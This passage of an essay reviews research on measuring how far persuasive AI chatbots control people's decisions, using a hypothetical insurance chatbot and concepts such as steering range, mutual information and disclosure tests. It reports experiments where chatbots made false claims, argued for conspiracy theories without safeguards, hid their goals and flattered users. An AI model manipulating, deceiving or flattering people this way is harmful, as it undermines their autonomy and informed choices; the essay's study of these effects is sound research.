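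Even an "untailored" chatbot can learn about someone during a conversation. People in the 2025 comparison group could explain what they thought and why, and the chatbot could respond to it. The experiments therefore measure what a profile adds when the chatbot can already respond to what people say. They don't isolate the effect of those responses, which matters more in Ruth's case because the insurer had no profile of her and learned about her son from the chat. The advantage of a conversation over a single written message, about 3 points in the 2025 experiments, includes any such effect. But a conversation also lasts longer and has room for more facts, so we can't say how much of the advantage comes from each.

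Making many arguments can also make tailoring unnecessary. In the example with ten considerations, a chatbot with no information about Ruth could list all five facts in favour of the policy, which together weigh more with her than the best three. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation of their 2026 results, that making more claims raises the chance that a person hears the argument they are most receptive to. A system that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour has less need to predict which one will work. In the debates, GPT-4 had instructions to write only a sentence or two at each stage, so choosing the right argument could have mattered more. The same may be true of advertisements, which have room for only one message.

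Results also depend on what researchers measure. Tailoring changed how people ranked the companies but not how likely they said they were to invest, whereas in the flood experiment it changed people's confidence in the experts but not their decisions. A small change in opinion is enough to reverse the order of two companies that someone rates almost equally, but losing a few points of confidence in the experts won't make someone who firmly supports a budget vote against it. Tailoring is therefore likely to make the most difference to decisions that are already close, such as Ruth's.

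### How long the effects last

Much of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later experiments against human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on giving had disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people another £1.

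These figures make AI look less dangerous as a way of changing what a population believes. They are less reassuring about single decisions, because the effect may need to last only until the person acts. Save the Children kept the donations even if the effect on the donors later wore off. If Ruth signs in the chat, she has 30 days to cancel, and more than half of the change in her opinion might have worn off by then. But she would still have to cancel, and many people don't get round to it.

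Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but there is little evidence for this. The covert assistant's influence did not clearly grow over eight weeks. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Over the five days, people became more willing to take its advice and felt closer to it, whether or not it used information about them.

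The personalised chatbots put people off at first. After one day, their users were less ready to take advice than users of the ordinary chatbot. Perhaps it feels intrusive when a stranger seems to know about you. However, one of the two personalised versions worked by remembering earlier conversations, so it had nothing to remember on the first day, and people resisted its advice too. The instructions to personalise may have made both versions worse advisers at first. A single conversation would therefore have given a misleading picture of how ready people were to take advice. The experiment measured that readiness only in general, because the chatbot wasn't trying to sell anything or change anyone's politics.

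### Whether persuasive systems are less accurate

The more persuasive systems in the 2025 experiments tended to make more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, which made it more persuasive, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

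It seems more likely that the number of claims persuaded people than that the false ones did, and a model that makes a great many claims may start to run out of true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by about 5 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

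People don't seem to notice when a persuader makes inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

This matters for the control objection, which is supposed to apply even when nothing false is said. If chatbots' influence came from false claims, an effective ban on such claims would be enough to deal with real chatbots, and Ruth's honest but irresistible one would be only hypothetical. None of these experiments compared a chatbot limited to true claims with an unrestricted one. But if people are persuaded by the number of claims, a ban would weaken a chatbot mainly by leaving it fewer claims to make, and it could still make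 many true ones about long-term care insurance.

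## Measuring how far an influencer can choose the outcome

Most chatbot experiments show how many people a system can win over to one side. They don't show how many it could have won over to the other side if its operator had wanted that, and the control objection depends on both. To measure both, researchers have to give the same system opposite goals.

### The steering range

Suppose the insurer lets researchers run an experiment on its customers. (The figures are invented.) Whenever a customer opens the chat, the researchers toss a coin. On heads the chatbot tries to sell the policy, and on tails it tries to talk the customer out of buying. It tailors its arguments to the customer in both cases. Of the customers it tries to sell to, 62% buy the policy, compared with 41% of those it tries to dissuade.

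The steering range is the difference between these two probabilities:

R = P(outcome | influencer aims for it) − P(outcome | influencer aims against it)

Here R is 21 percentage points. A steering range of 100 points would mean that the insurer's goal determined every purchase, and a range of 0 would mean that it made no difference. At 21 points, someone who learned only whether a customer bought the policy could guess how the coin landed and be right 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% if she had learned nothing.

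The researchers also test what the insurer could do without tailoring. They use a trial run to find the message that sells best and the one that dissuades best, then show each one to a new group.

| | Buy when the insurer sells | Buy when it dissuades | Steering range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored chat | 62% | 41% | 21 points |
| Best untailored message | 60% | 43% | 17 points |

Tailoring therefore adds 4 points, which is much harder to detect than the 21-point steering range. To have an 80% chance of detecting the steering range at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 85 people in each of two groups. For the same chance of detecting the 4 points, they would need about 4,700 in each of four groups.

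The idea behind this measure goes back at least to 1957, when Dahl's *The Concept of Power* defined one person's power over another as a difference between two probabilities. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, whether or not his professor politely suggests it, and a 99% chance if the professor threatens to fail him. The threat therefore gives the professor 98 percentage points of power over the student's holiday reading. Someone who stands on a street corner "commanding" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all obey, because they would have kept to the right anyway.

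Dahl's measure compares what people do when the influencer acts with what they do when it doesn't, while the steering range compares what they do when the influencer pursues opposite goals. Suppose 50% of customers buy the policy after reading a neutral leaflet. The sales chat then scores 12 points on Dahl's measure, which leaves out the 9 points by which the chatbot could have moved people the other way. The steering range includes both, but doesn't show how much of the effect lies in each direction. The bank that warned its customers about a scam, and so cut the share who paid from 50% to 2%, had a steering range of 48 points, all in one direction. So it is also worth measuring what people do without the influence.

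The two measures also give different results for contrary people. Dahl imagines a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday but always goes swimming if his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. On Dahl's measure, the father has negative power. But a father who understands his son can keep him at home by saying nothing, or get him to go swimming by asking him to stay, so his steering range is 100 points.

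In an experiment reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then randomly assigned a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards to argue for or against the theory. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference of almost 26 points. This figure measures belief rather than the probability of doing something, so it isn't directly comparable with the 21 points in the example.

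### What the average hides

A steering range of 21 points doesn't mean that the insurer could choose what 21% of its customers do. There are four kinds of customer:

- *steerable* customers buy if the chatbot sells and don't buy if it dissuades;
- *committed buyers* buy either way;
- *committed refusers* don't buy either way;
- *contrary* customers buy only if the chatbot tries to dissuade them.

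When the chatbot sells, the steerable customers and the committed buyers buy, so together they make up 62% of the total. When it dissuades, the committed buyers and the contrary customers buy, so together they make up 41%. Subtracting one from the other gives:

steerable − contrary = 21%

If no customers are contrary, 21% are steerable. If some are contrary, the steerable share is higher by the same amount, because each contrary customer cancels out a steerable one in the average. Steerable customers all refuse when the chatbot dissuades, and only 59% of customers refuse then, so at most 59% are steerable. They also all buy when it sells, but this only limits them to 62%. The share of customers whose decision the insurer could choose is therefore somewhere between 21% and 59%.

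Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive these bounds for any yes-or-no outcome and prove that nobody can narrow them without other kinds of data or further assumptions. A larger experiment wouldn't help. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that randomisation provides no information about how the same person's two possible outcomes are related, because each person has only one of the two conversations.

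The same paper points out that the true figure reaches such limits only in extreme cases. For 59% of the insurer's customers to be steerable, 38% would have to be contrary and nobody could be a committed refuser. That is hard to believe about a policy that costs $3,000 a year. If nobody is contrary, the steerable share is exactly 21%, which is probably closer to the truth, although a pushy sales pitch does put some people off.

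*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) discusses when each extreme is plausible. If two treatments differ only in strength, like two doses of the same drug, a person who does better than someone else on one will probably do at least as well as that person on the other. If the treatments suit opposite kinds of people, those who do well on one will tend to do badly on the other. In the insurance case, the first assumption gives 21% and the second gives 59%.

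All of this assumes that each customer's response to each chat is settled in advance. The response may instead depend partly on chance, such as what kind of day she has had. Every customer might have a 62% chance of buying after one chat and a 41% chance after the other. The insurer would then influence everyone modestly but largely control no one, so premise 2 would be false for every customer. If instead a fifth of customers would do whatever the insurer chose, premise 2 would be true for that fifth. An experiment in which each person decides once gives the same result in both cases.

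### Designs that would narrow the bounds

One option is to find out more about people before the chat. Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* that measuring people's characteristics can give narrower bounds. Suppose the researchers first ask customers which way they are leaning, and half lean each way.

| Customers | Buy when the insurer sells | Buy when it dissuades | Steerable, at least | Steerable, at most |
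|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards buying | 90% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Leaning against | 34% | 12% | 22% | 34% |
| Everyone | 62% | 41% | 21% | 32% |

The overall results are the same as before, but the upper limit on the share of steerable people has fallen from 59% to 32%. Among people leaning towards buying, only 30% refuse when the chatbot tries to dissuade them, so at most 30% of them are steerable.

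Tian and Pearl show that combining the experiment with data on people who choose for themselves can narrow the bounds further than either kind of data alone. Suppose the insurer also lets similar customers pick between the two chats. Half pick the selling chat, and 90% of them buy. The other half pick the dissuading chat, and 10% of them buy. A contrary customer refuses after picking the selling chat or buys after picking the dissuading chat. Only 10% of all customers do either, so at most 10% are contrary and at most 31% are steerable.

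For small decisions that people make often, researchers could randomise what the chatbot promotes each time. If someone buys 40 books with the help of a chatbot that promotes a random publisher for each purchase, the researchers can estimate a steering range for that one reader. Doing this for many readers would also show whether the influence was small for everyone or concentrated on a few. The method wouldn't work for decisions people rarely make, such as buying long-term care insurance.

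Costello and colleagues tested how well personal characteristics predict who is easy to steer. The estimated swing between the two goals was 17.5 points in the quarter of people their model rated hardest to move and 39.1 points in the quarter it rated easiest. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while frequent users of AI moved less. Age and politics had no reliable effect. A company that could predict these differences would have a much larger steering range over some users than the average suggests.

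### Mutual information

The steering range suits a yes-or-no outcome, but an influencer may have many outcomes to choose from. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, covers both cases. It measures how much you would learn about the influencer's goal by seeing what the target did. Its unit is the bit, the amount you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

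To calculate it for the insurer, start with the uncertainty about whether a customer will buy. If she buys with probability p, this is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When both goals are equally likely, 51.5% of customers buy overall, so the uncertainty about whether a customer buys is 0.999 bits. If the insurer's goal is known, the probability of a purchase, p, is 62% or 41% depending on the goal, and the uncertainty averages 0.967 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.03 bits. It would be 1 bit, the maximum, if the insurer's goal always determined whether the customer bought.

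The tailored chat's mutual information of 0.032 bits looks tiny beside its steering range of 21 points out of 100. This is because, when about half of people buy, mutual information grows roughly with the square of the steering range, so doubling the range roughly quadruples the information. The best untailored messages give 0.021 bits. Tailoring therefore increases the steering range by about a quarter but the mutual information by about half, so a company could make tailoring seem less important by publishing only the steering range.

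Mutual information becomes more useful when there are more outcomes. Suppose a different chatbot sells five policies. It gets 62% of customers to buy whichever one is the month's priority, and 9.5% buy each of the other four. Its steering range for any one policy is 52.5 points. A chatbot with the same steering range over a single yes-or-no purchase would score about 0.2 bits, but this one scores 0.6 because the insurer can choose among five outcomes. The maximum score also rises, from 1 bit to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

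Researchers who study artificial agents use a closely related quantity called empowerment. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as a measure of "how much control or influence" an agent has. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) points out that it reflects how well the agent's actions control the outcome and how varied the possible outcomes are. These two factors are close to the first two dimensions of control.

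Empowerment is the mutual information an agent would achieve with the best possible mix of actions, whereas the calculation for the insurer assumed that both goals were equally likely. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows why this difference can matter, using an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks among them at random, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit, but its empowerment is one bit because it can choose either of two results. Similarly, an insurer with 99 scripts that sell and one that dissuades has as much choice over the outcome as an insurer with one of each. An auditor who sampled the first insurer's scripts at random would probably miss this.

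However, mutual information does not measure whether the outcome matches the influencer's aim. A chatbot that always produced the opposite of what the insurer wanted would also score a full bit, so it is best to report the steering range as well.

### Performative power

Outsiders often don't know what a platform is aiming for, and they can't tell it to aim for something else. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. It is the largest average change that a firm could cause in the people who use its service:

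P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of users, and F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as changing its ranking algorithm. User u now does z(u), and would do z_f(u) if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart these are, E averages over chance, and "sup" takes the largest result over all actions in F.

In the insurance example, let z be the probability that a customer buys, and suppose everyone currently reads the neutral leaflet. If the sales chat would raise each person's probability by 12 points, the dissuading chat would lower it by 9, and the insurer has no other options, then P is 12 points. Hardt and colleagues show that switching between any two of a firm's actions changes z for its users by at most 2P. The steering range here is 21 points (12 + 9), within the limit of 24.

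Changes in opposite directions add up in this formula instead of cancelling out. If a new ranking made half of users 10 points more likely to click on a story and the other half 10 points less likely, the average treatment effect would be zero, but performative power would be at least 10 points.

Nobody could test every action a firm might take. But P is the largest effect any of those actions could have, so the measured effect of any one of them is a lower bound on P.

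Hardt and colleagues also examine what makes a firm powerful, using a simple model in which people change how they present themselves to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. A firm can push each person to their limit only by setting a separate rule for each person. Competition reduces a firm's power, and when two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero. The people in this model respond rationally to incentives, so we can learn little from it about persuasion, but it suggests why it might matter whether Ruth can easily get advice elsewhere.

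### Measuring the power of a search engine

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service in search results. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used the case to show how to measure performative power from outside a company. They couldn't change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that changed what participants saw. Each time a participant searched, the extension hid the page, chose an arrangement at random, applied it and showed the page again, usually within about 40 milliseconds. Some arrangements swapped two of the top three results, while others hid advertisements and shopping boxes.

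Over five months, the 85 participants made 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google. The top result got 43% of clicks in its normal place, 24% when it was swapped with the second result, and about 16% when it was swapped with the third. By this measure, Google has a steering range of at least 27 percentage points over clicks on its top result, and it could presumably widen that range by moving the result to the second page.

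Moving the top result down one place and also adding a shopping box and advertisements had a larger estimated effect, reducing its clicks by 66%. To estimate this, the researchers took searches where Google normally displayed a shopping box, hid the box and any advertisements in a random selection of them, and compared the arrangements.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they trusted, in person or by email, so the participants weren't a representative sample. However, the Commission had reported a similar-sized effect in the UK when a result moved down two places. A more important limit is that clicking a link commits people to very little. For example, someone looking for a pancake recipe may not care which of the top three results she opens.

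### One contact and many

The extension picked a new arrangement for each search. This works only if the arrangement of one search doesn't affect what people do in the next, which is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small. That assumption is reasonable for swapped search results, but Ruth's feed might influence her by gradually changing what she considers normal, which the assumption rules out. If researchers switched her feed at random between frightening and reassuring stories every day, her decision on any day would reflect both kinds, and they might find no difference. To measure repeated influence, they would have to assign each person one goal at random and keep to it for months.

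Small effects can also accumulate without changing what anyone considers normal. Suppose Ruth thinks about the policy once a month, and each time she has a 2% chance of buying it if her feed promotes it and a 1% chance if her feed discourages it. Suppose also that the feed works equally well every month. The steering range is only 1 point in the first month. After three years it is 21 points, because 52% of people like her would have bought the policy if their feeds promoted it and 30% if their feeds discouraged it. After 25 years it falls to about 5 points, because nearly everyone has bought the policy. A steering range therefore means little unless we know the period it covers.

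An influencer who meets the target repeatedly can also learn from how she responds. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) accounts for this kind of learning in measuring how much a person can affect an environment they share with a robot. It measures the effect in bits, added up over a whole period in which the person can react to what happens. One can then compare the total with log₂ N, the number of bits needed to specify one of N equally likely goals. Being able to react can't reduce the maximum total, because someone who can react can also ignore what they see. For the same reason, a chatbot that can say anything a leaflet says should have at least as large a steering range as the leaflet, provided it uses its options well.

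### One person and a population

Applying an effect measured on individuals to a population requires another assumption, that what one person sees doesn't affect what others do. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that this should hold for search advertising over a short period, since people generally don't see each other's clicks. The assumption is less plausible for insurance. If the chatbot persuades half of Ruth's friends, they may persuade her, even if the coin put her in the group the chatbot was trying to dissuade. Researchers could address this by giving everyone in a town the same version, but they would then need many towns.

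An influencer can control a total even if it can't control any one person's decision. If 10,000 customers decide independently, the insurer can expect about 6,200 sales when it tries to sell and 4,100 when it tries to dissuade them, and chance will rarely change either number by more than 100. Similarly, a party that uses stochastic manipulation might have a steering range of half a point over each voter but nearly 100 points over who wins a close election.

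Power over a population also depends on how many people the influencer reaches. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a price comparison site. Google supplies 80% of the site's search traffic, and 70% of that comes when the site is one of the top two results. Suppose Google could take away about 53% of the clicks in those positions, a cautious figure based on the 66% from the browser experiment. It could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic.

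This multiplication works because every visit counts the same. Dahl doubted that, when responses differ, there was any satisfying way to combine the number of people, the kind of response and the change in probability. For example, a professor can get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the local police can stop about half of the students who park nearby from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought any answer to which of them has more power would be arbitrary.

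### The teacher problem

A geography teacher tells her class that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and 95% of them get it right in the test. If she had told them it was Sydney, only 5% would have. Her steering range is 90 points, more than four times the insurer's, but she has only taught them a correct fact. A large steering range therefore doesn't show by itself that an influencer has wronged anyone. Hardt and colleagues similarly write of their own measure that "harm and power are two distinct normative concepts".

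We should count even goals that the influencer would never adopt, so it doesn't matter that she would never have told them it was Sydney. If we counted only goals that the influencer might adopt, an insurer that always wanted to sell would have no steering range, however irresistible its chatbot was.

A more promising measure is what an influencer could achieve without saying anything false. The teacher has no honest way to convince her class that the capital is Sydney. She could leave Canberra out of the lesson, or mention that Sydney is the largest city and hope they draw the wrong conclusion, but her steering range would be smaller. Costello and colleagues found something similar when they told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories were about as effective as before, reducing belief by 11 points, but its arguments in favour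 raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. Since about nine in ten of the theories were false, the instruction mainly reduced the chatbot's power to mislead.

Some systems limit their operator's choice without any such instruction. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote the theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theories in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. The model was clearly persuasive, but the researchers couldn't use it to raise belief.

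Restricting an influencer to true claims helps much less when a question has no right answer. The considerations for and against Ruth's policy balance, so the chatbot can argue honestly for either side. A good debating teacher could likewise convince most of her class that voting should be compulsory, or that it shouldn't be, without telling them anything false. Her steering range, measured at the end of the lesson, might well be larger than the insurer's. But her pupils know that she is arguing for practice, and she will argue the other side in the next lesson.

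## Measuring whether people could resist and would accept how they were influenced

The debating teacher can bring most of her class to either conclusion, so her steering range doesn't distinguish her from the insurer's chatbot. To tell them apart, we need to know whether her pupils could have resisted her, whether they would change their minds if they learned what she left out, and whether a bad argument would have persuaded them as easily as a good one. Researchers can test all three, but each test can go wrong in a different way.

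### Testing resistance

A resistance test gives some people help in holding out, then measures how much influence is left. Suppose the researchers at Ruth's insurer add a second random draw to their coin toss. It decides whether a customer gets no help, a warning about the chatbot, or a conversation with an independent adviser. (The figures are again invented.)

| | Buy when the insurer sells | Buy when it dissuades | Steering range |
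|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62% | 41% | 21 points |
| Warning | 52% | 31% | 21 points |
| Independent adviser | 55% | 46% | 9 points |

The adviser removed more than half of the steering range, while the warning left it unchanged. The warning made customers warier of insurance, cutting purchases by 10 points whether the chatbot argued for or against the policy, so the insurer's goal mattered as much as before. A test of only the selling chatbot would have missed this and made the warning look more helpful, because the adviser cut sales by only 7 points. The more of the steering range that remains despite such help, the more controlling the influence is.

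Influence is resistible if people could resist it when they wanted to, so a test of resistibility also needs participants who want to resist. A driver who ignores a warning about her navigation app may be happy with the route, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she could resist the app's influence.

### What warnings achieve

Carrella and colleagues tested warnings about microtargeting on 1,767 people in three studies. Each person rated 15 political advertisements, ten of which matched their level of openness to experience. Five of those ten came with a popup warning. People rated the matched advertisements 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others on a five-point scale. The popup reduced those ratings by 0.03 points in the first two studies and 0.06 in the third, and only the reduction in the third study was statistically significant.

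Carrella and colleagues conclude that the popup had practically no effect. But they treated any effect smaller than about 0.13 points as practically zero, and 0.13 points is more than half of the advantage they were trying to remove. In the third study, the popup removed an estimated 37% of that advantage. The participants also had little reason to resist. They had agreed to share their personality scores, and some may have taken the popup as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

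Warnings about chatbots have worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that tried to change their views. Some first read that AI systems can be instructed to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning cut the change in people's views by 48%, and also telling them which side the model would take made no significant further difference. The model mostly argued against people's starting positions, so some of the measured change may have been extreme answers drifting back towards the middle. A warning wouldn't prevent that drift, so this one may have cut actual persuasion by more than half.

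The effect of a warning depends on its content. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that promoted a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and a direction to hide its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points. These people reported arguing back more, but they weren't significantly angrier.

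The warning and "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues had much less effect. One possible reason is that people in a political conversation often have a view to defend, whereas someone choosing between five unfamiliar novels doesn't. Knowing that one is sponsored doesn't tell her which of the others she would enjoy more.

### Noticing an influence without resisting it

Training can make people much better at spotting personalised advertisements. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, showed women the beauty advertisements that Matz and colleagues had written for introverts and extraverts, and asked which were aimed at their own personality. Women who had first completed a short questionnaire about extraversion and seen their score were right 90% of the time, while women who had answered questions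 about technology instead were right 64% of the time. In a second experiment, the questionnaire helped even without the score, but reading a description of extraversion didn't. Neither experiment measured whether the women found the advertisements less persuasive once they could recognise them.

People may recognise a problem with a chatbot without becoming better able to resist its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Banners warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less and consider it less objective. The banners had no detectable effect on how far people thought they were in the right, or on their willingness to apologise and make amends. A researcher who asked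 only about trust would have concluded that the warning worked. Because everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, the experiment can't show how much it influenced them.

People sometimes don't notice the influence. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the summary of two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested biased ways to continue their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the views the suggestions favoured, and warning them about the bias before or afterwards didn't reduce the shift. Most described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", according to The Transmitter.

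A warning about AI influence may work best when the AI makes claims that people can dispute. For example, someone who is suspicious of a chatbot promoting a housing policy can question its claims. Flattery contains few claims that people would want to question, and an AI's suggestion that they accept while writing becomes part of their own essay.

### Money, time and a rival adviser

Paying people to be right gives them a reason to resist bad advice. In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Those who worked alone got 70% right, compared with 55% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, argued for the wrong answer. So people could be misled even when they were paid to be right, but since everyone could earn the money, the experiment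 doesn't show how much it helped them resist. A resistance test would have to vary the payment. It should also pay people for being right instead of for sticking to their first answer, because someone paid to stick to an answer can keep reporting it after she stops believing it.

The quiz takers did get better at resisting Claude's wrong advice with practice. They followed it about 1.6 percentage points less often with each question, while how often they followed its right advice did not decline significantly. Ruth will probably buy long-term care insurance only once, so she won't get any practice.

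Time to reflect seems to help people resist influence less than one might expect. In *Nudgeability*, a review of when people are susceptible to nudges, De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) report that extra time doesn't weaken the pull of a default, the option people get if they do nothing. Asking people to state their preferences first can weaken that pull, and prompting them to list the good points of the alternative can remove it. A fair test of reflection would therefore compare customers who only wait a day before buying the policy with customers who wait a day and write down the case against it.

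The strongest evidence on rival advisers comes from experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, people learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Average belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. In a related experiment with standard GPT-4o, one participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

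In a later experiment, corrections again reversed the effect of arguments for the theories but preserved the effect of arguments against them. We would hope that a rival adviser would also undo misleading persuasion and leave the rest alone. But a real rival might arrive a week later, and nobody would have told people beforehand that the first adviser was lying.

### Pushing people against their preferences

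Another way to test resistance is to ask people what they want before the influence begins, then see whether it works on those who want something else. De Ridder and colleagues conclude that nudges rarely do. For example, a default that put part of people's tax refunds into savings had no effect on people who had already planned how to spend the money. Nudges also have little effect on people who already want what the nudge promotes. They work best on people who are indifferent or torn.

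This evidence is reassuring about nudges in cafeterias, but it has gaps. Some of the studies didn't measure preferences and mentioned them only afterwards, to explain why a nudge had failed. Most of the studies concerned simple choices that few people object to, such as eating healthily. In one field study, a default electricity contract led poorer households to pay more than they would have wanted to. The finding that nudges fail against clear preferences also offers little protection to Ruth, because she is one of the people in the middle.

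### The disclosure test

Dowding and Oprea's hypothetical disclosure test starts from a definition of manipulation. They hold that an influence is non-manipulative if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. *Suitable reasons.* The influencer offers only reasons that the influencer also thinks support the conclusion, even if other reasons weigh against it.
2. *Testimonial honesty.* The influencer intends to provide relevant and true information, and doesn't hide anything important about their intentions.

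The first condition allows a teetotaller to recommend one brewery over another, as long as she thinks her reasons for preferring it are good. For the second, Dowding and Oprea suggest that she ask herself what information she would want if she were making the decision. She doesn't have to mention everything she knows. An insurance manager who wouldn't buy a policy without seeing the cost tables would therefore have trouble defending a chatbot that leaves them out.

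Dowding and Oprea judge how manipulative an influence is by imagining that the influencer explains it honestly, then asking how embarrassed the influencer would be and whether the target would feel manipulated. A cafeteria could say without embarrassment that it puts healthy food at eye level because it wants people to eat better. A supermarket might be more embarrassed to say that it sells those shelves to the highest bidder. The insurer would have to tell Ruth that it chose three facts because they were likely to persuade her, left out five drawbacks, and would have pushed the annuity if that had been the month's priority.

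Researchers can test whether people would accept how they were influenced by telling them how it was done. Suppose they randomly divide customers who have just bought the policy into four groups and give all of them an easy way to cancel.

| What buyers learn | Cancel |
|---|---|
| Only that they can cancel | 8% |
| How the chatbot chose its arguments and what it knew about them | 15% |
| The five drawbacks it left out | 24% |
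| Both | 30% |

The first group is needed because some people will cancel whatever they are told. In this example, full disclosure leads an extra 22% of buyers to cancel, which suggests these sales depended on what the buyers didn't know. The more extra cancellations there are, the more controlling the influence was. Most of the extra cancellations here come from learning about the drawbacks, so the chatbot's selection of facts mattered more than any objection to how it worked.

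Salvi and colleagues ran something close to this test. They told people which books had been promoted, then let them decide again whether to keep their book or take a dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points when the chatbot had tried to persuade people, by 3.2 points when it had only shown sponsored books first, and by 1.2 points with the search engine. About a third of people had kept their book at first, so a drop of 5 points is roughly one in seven of those people.

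The experiment shows whether people still preferred a book to a dollar, but not which book they would have picked without the chatbot's influence. Nobody could swap their book for another one, and the figures include people who hadn't chosen a sponsored book. Both limits weaken the apparent evidence that most people stood by their choice.

### Why people reverse, and why they don't

Someone may cancel because she is annoyed with the insurer. Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop in their experiment as a reaction against manipulation. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels throughout, although being told which books were sponsored gave them much less new information. Researchers could separate annoyance from second thoughts by offering an identical policy from another company, at the same price, to everyone who cancels. If Ruth takes it, she objected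 to the insurer but still wanted the cover.

People also stick with decisions they regret, because cancelling takes effort or they don't want to admit a mistake. De Ridder and colleagues cite research in which very few people revised a choice when they had the opportunity, and treat this as indirect evidence that the nudge hadn't overruled their preferences. But inertia, which also makes defaults work, could equally explain why so few people revised their choice. Researchers could reduce this problem by requiring every buyer to choose again, with no default.

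Researchers also can't rely on people's explanations of what influenced them. Dowding and Oprea describe an experiment in California that compared messages encouraging people to save energy. Telling residents that most of their neighbours were already doing so had the largest effect on their electricity use, yet residents said that their neighbours' habits were the least important reason. If Ruth says that the chatbot's remarks about her son made no difference, she may well be wrong. A safer test is to leave such remarks out of some conversations at random and compare what customers do.

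Telling people how they are being influenced also influences them, and it can strengthen or weaken the original effect. In some experiments that de Ridder and colleagues review, defaults worked better after disclosure, including one where students learned that the university had chosen the default. In the book experiment, some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A warning can also make people distrust good advice. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether their warning also weakened accurate or beneficial persuasion. Researchers should therefore give the same warning to people who talk to a balanced adviser. If those people learn less as a result, part of the warning's effect is to make people suspicious of good and bad advice alike.

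### Asking whether people accept the influence

A customer can keep the policy and still resent how the insurer sold it. Researchers should therefore ask her separately whether she would have agreed to the influence if she had understood it, which is close to Aylsworth's condition for shaping someone's desires. The question should state how strong the influence is by telling her that the chatbot can determine the decision of about one in five customers.

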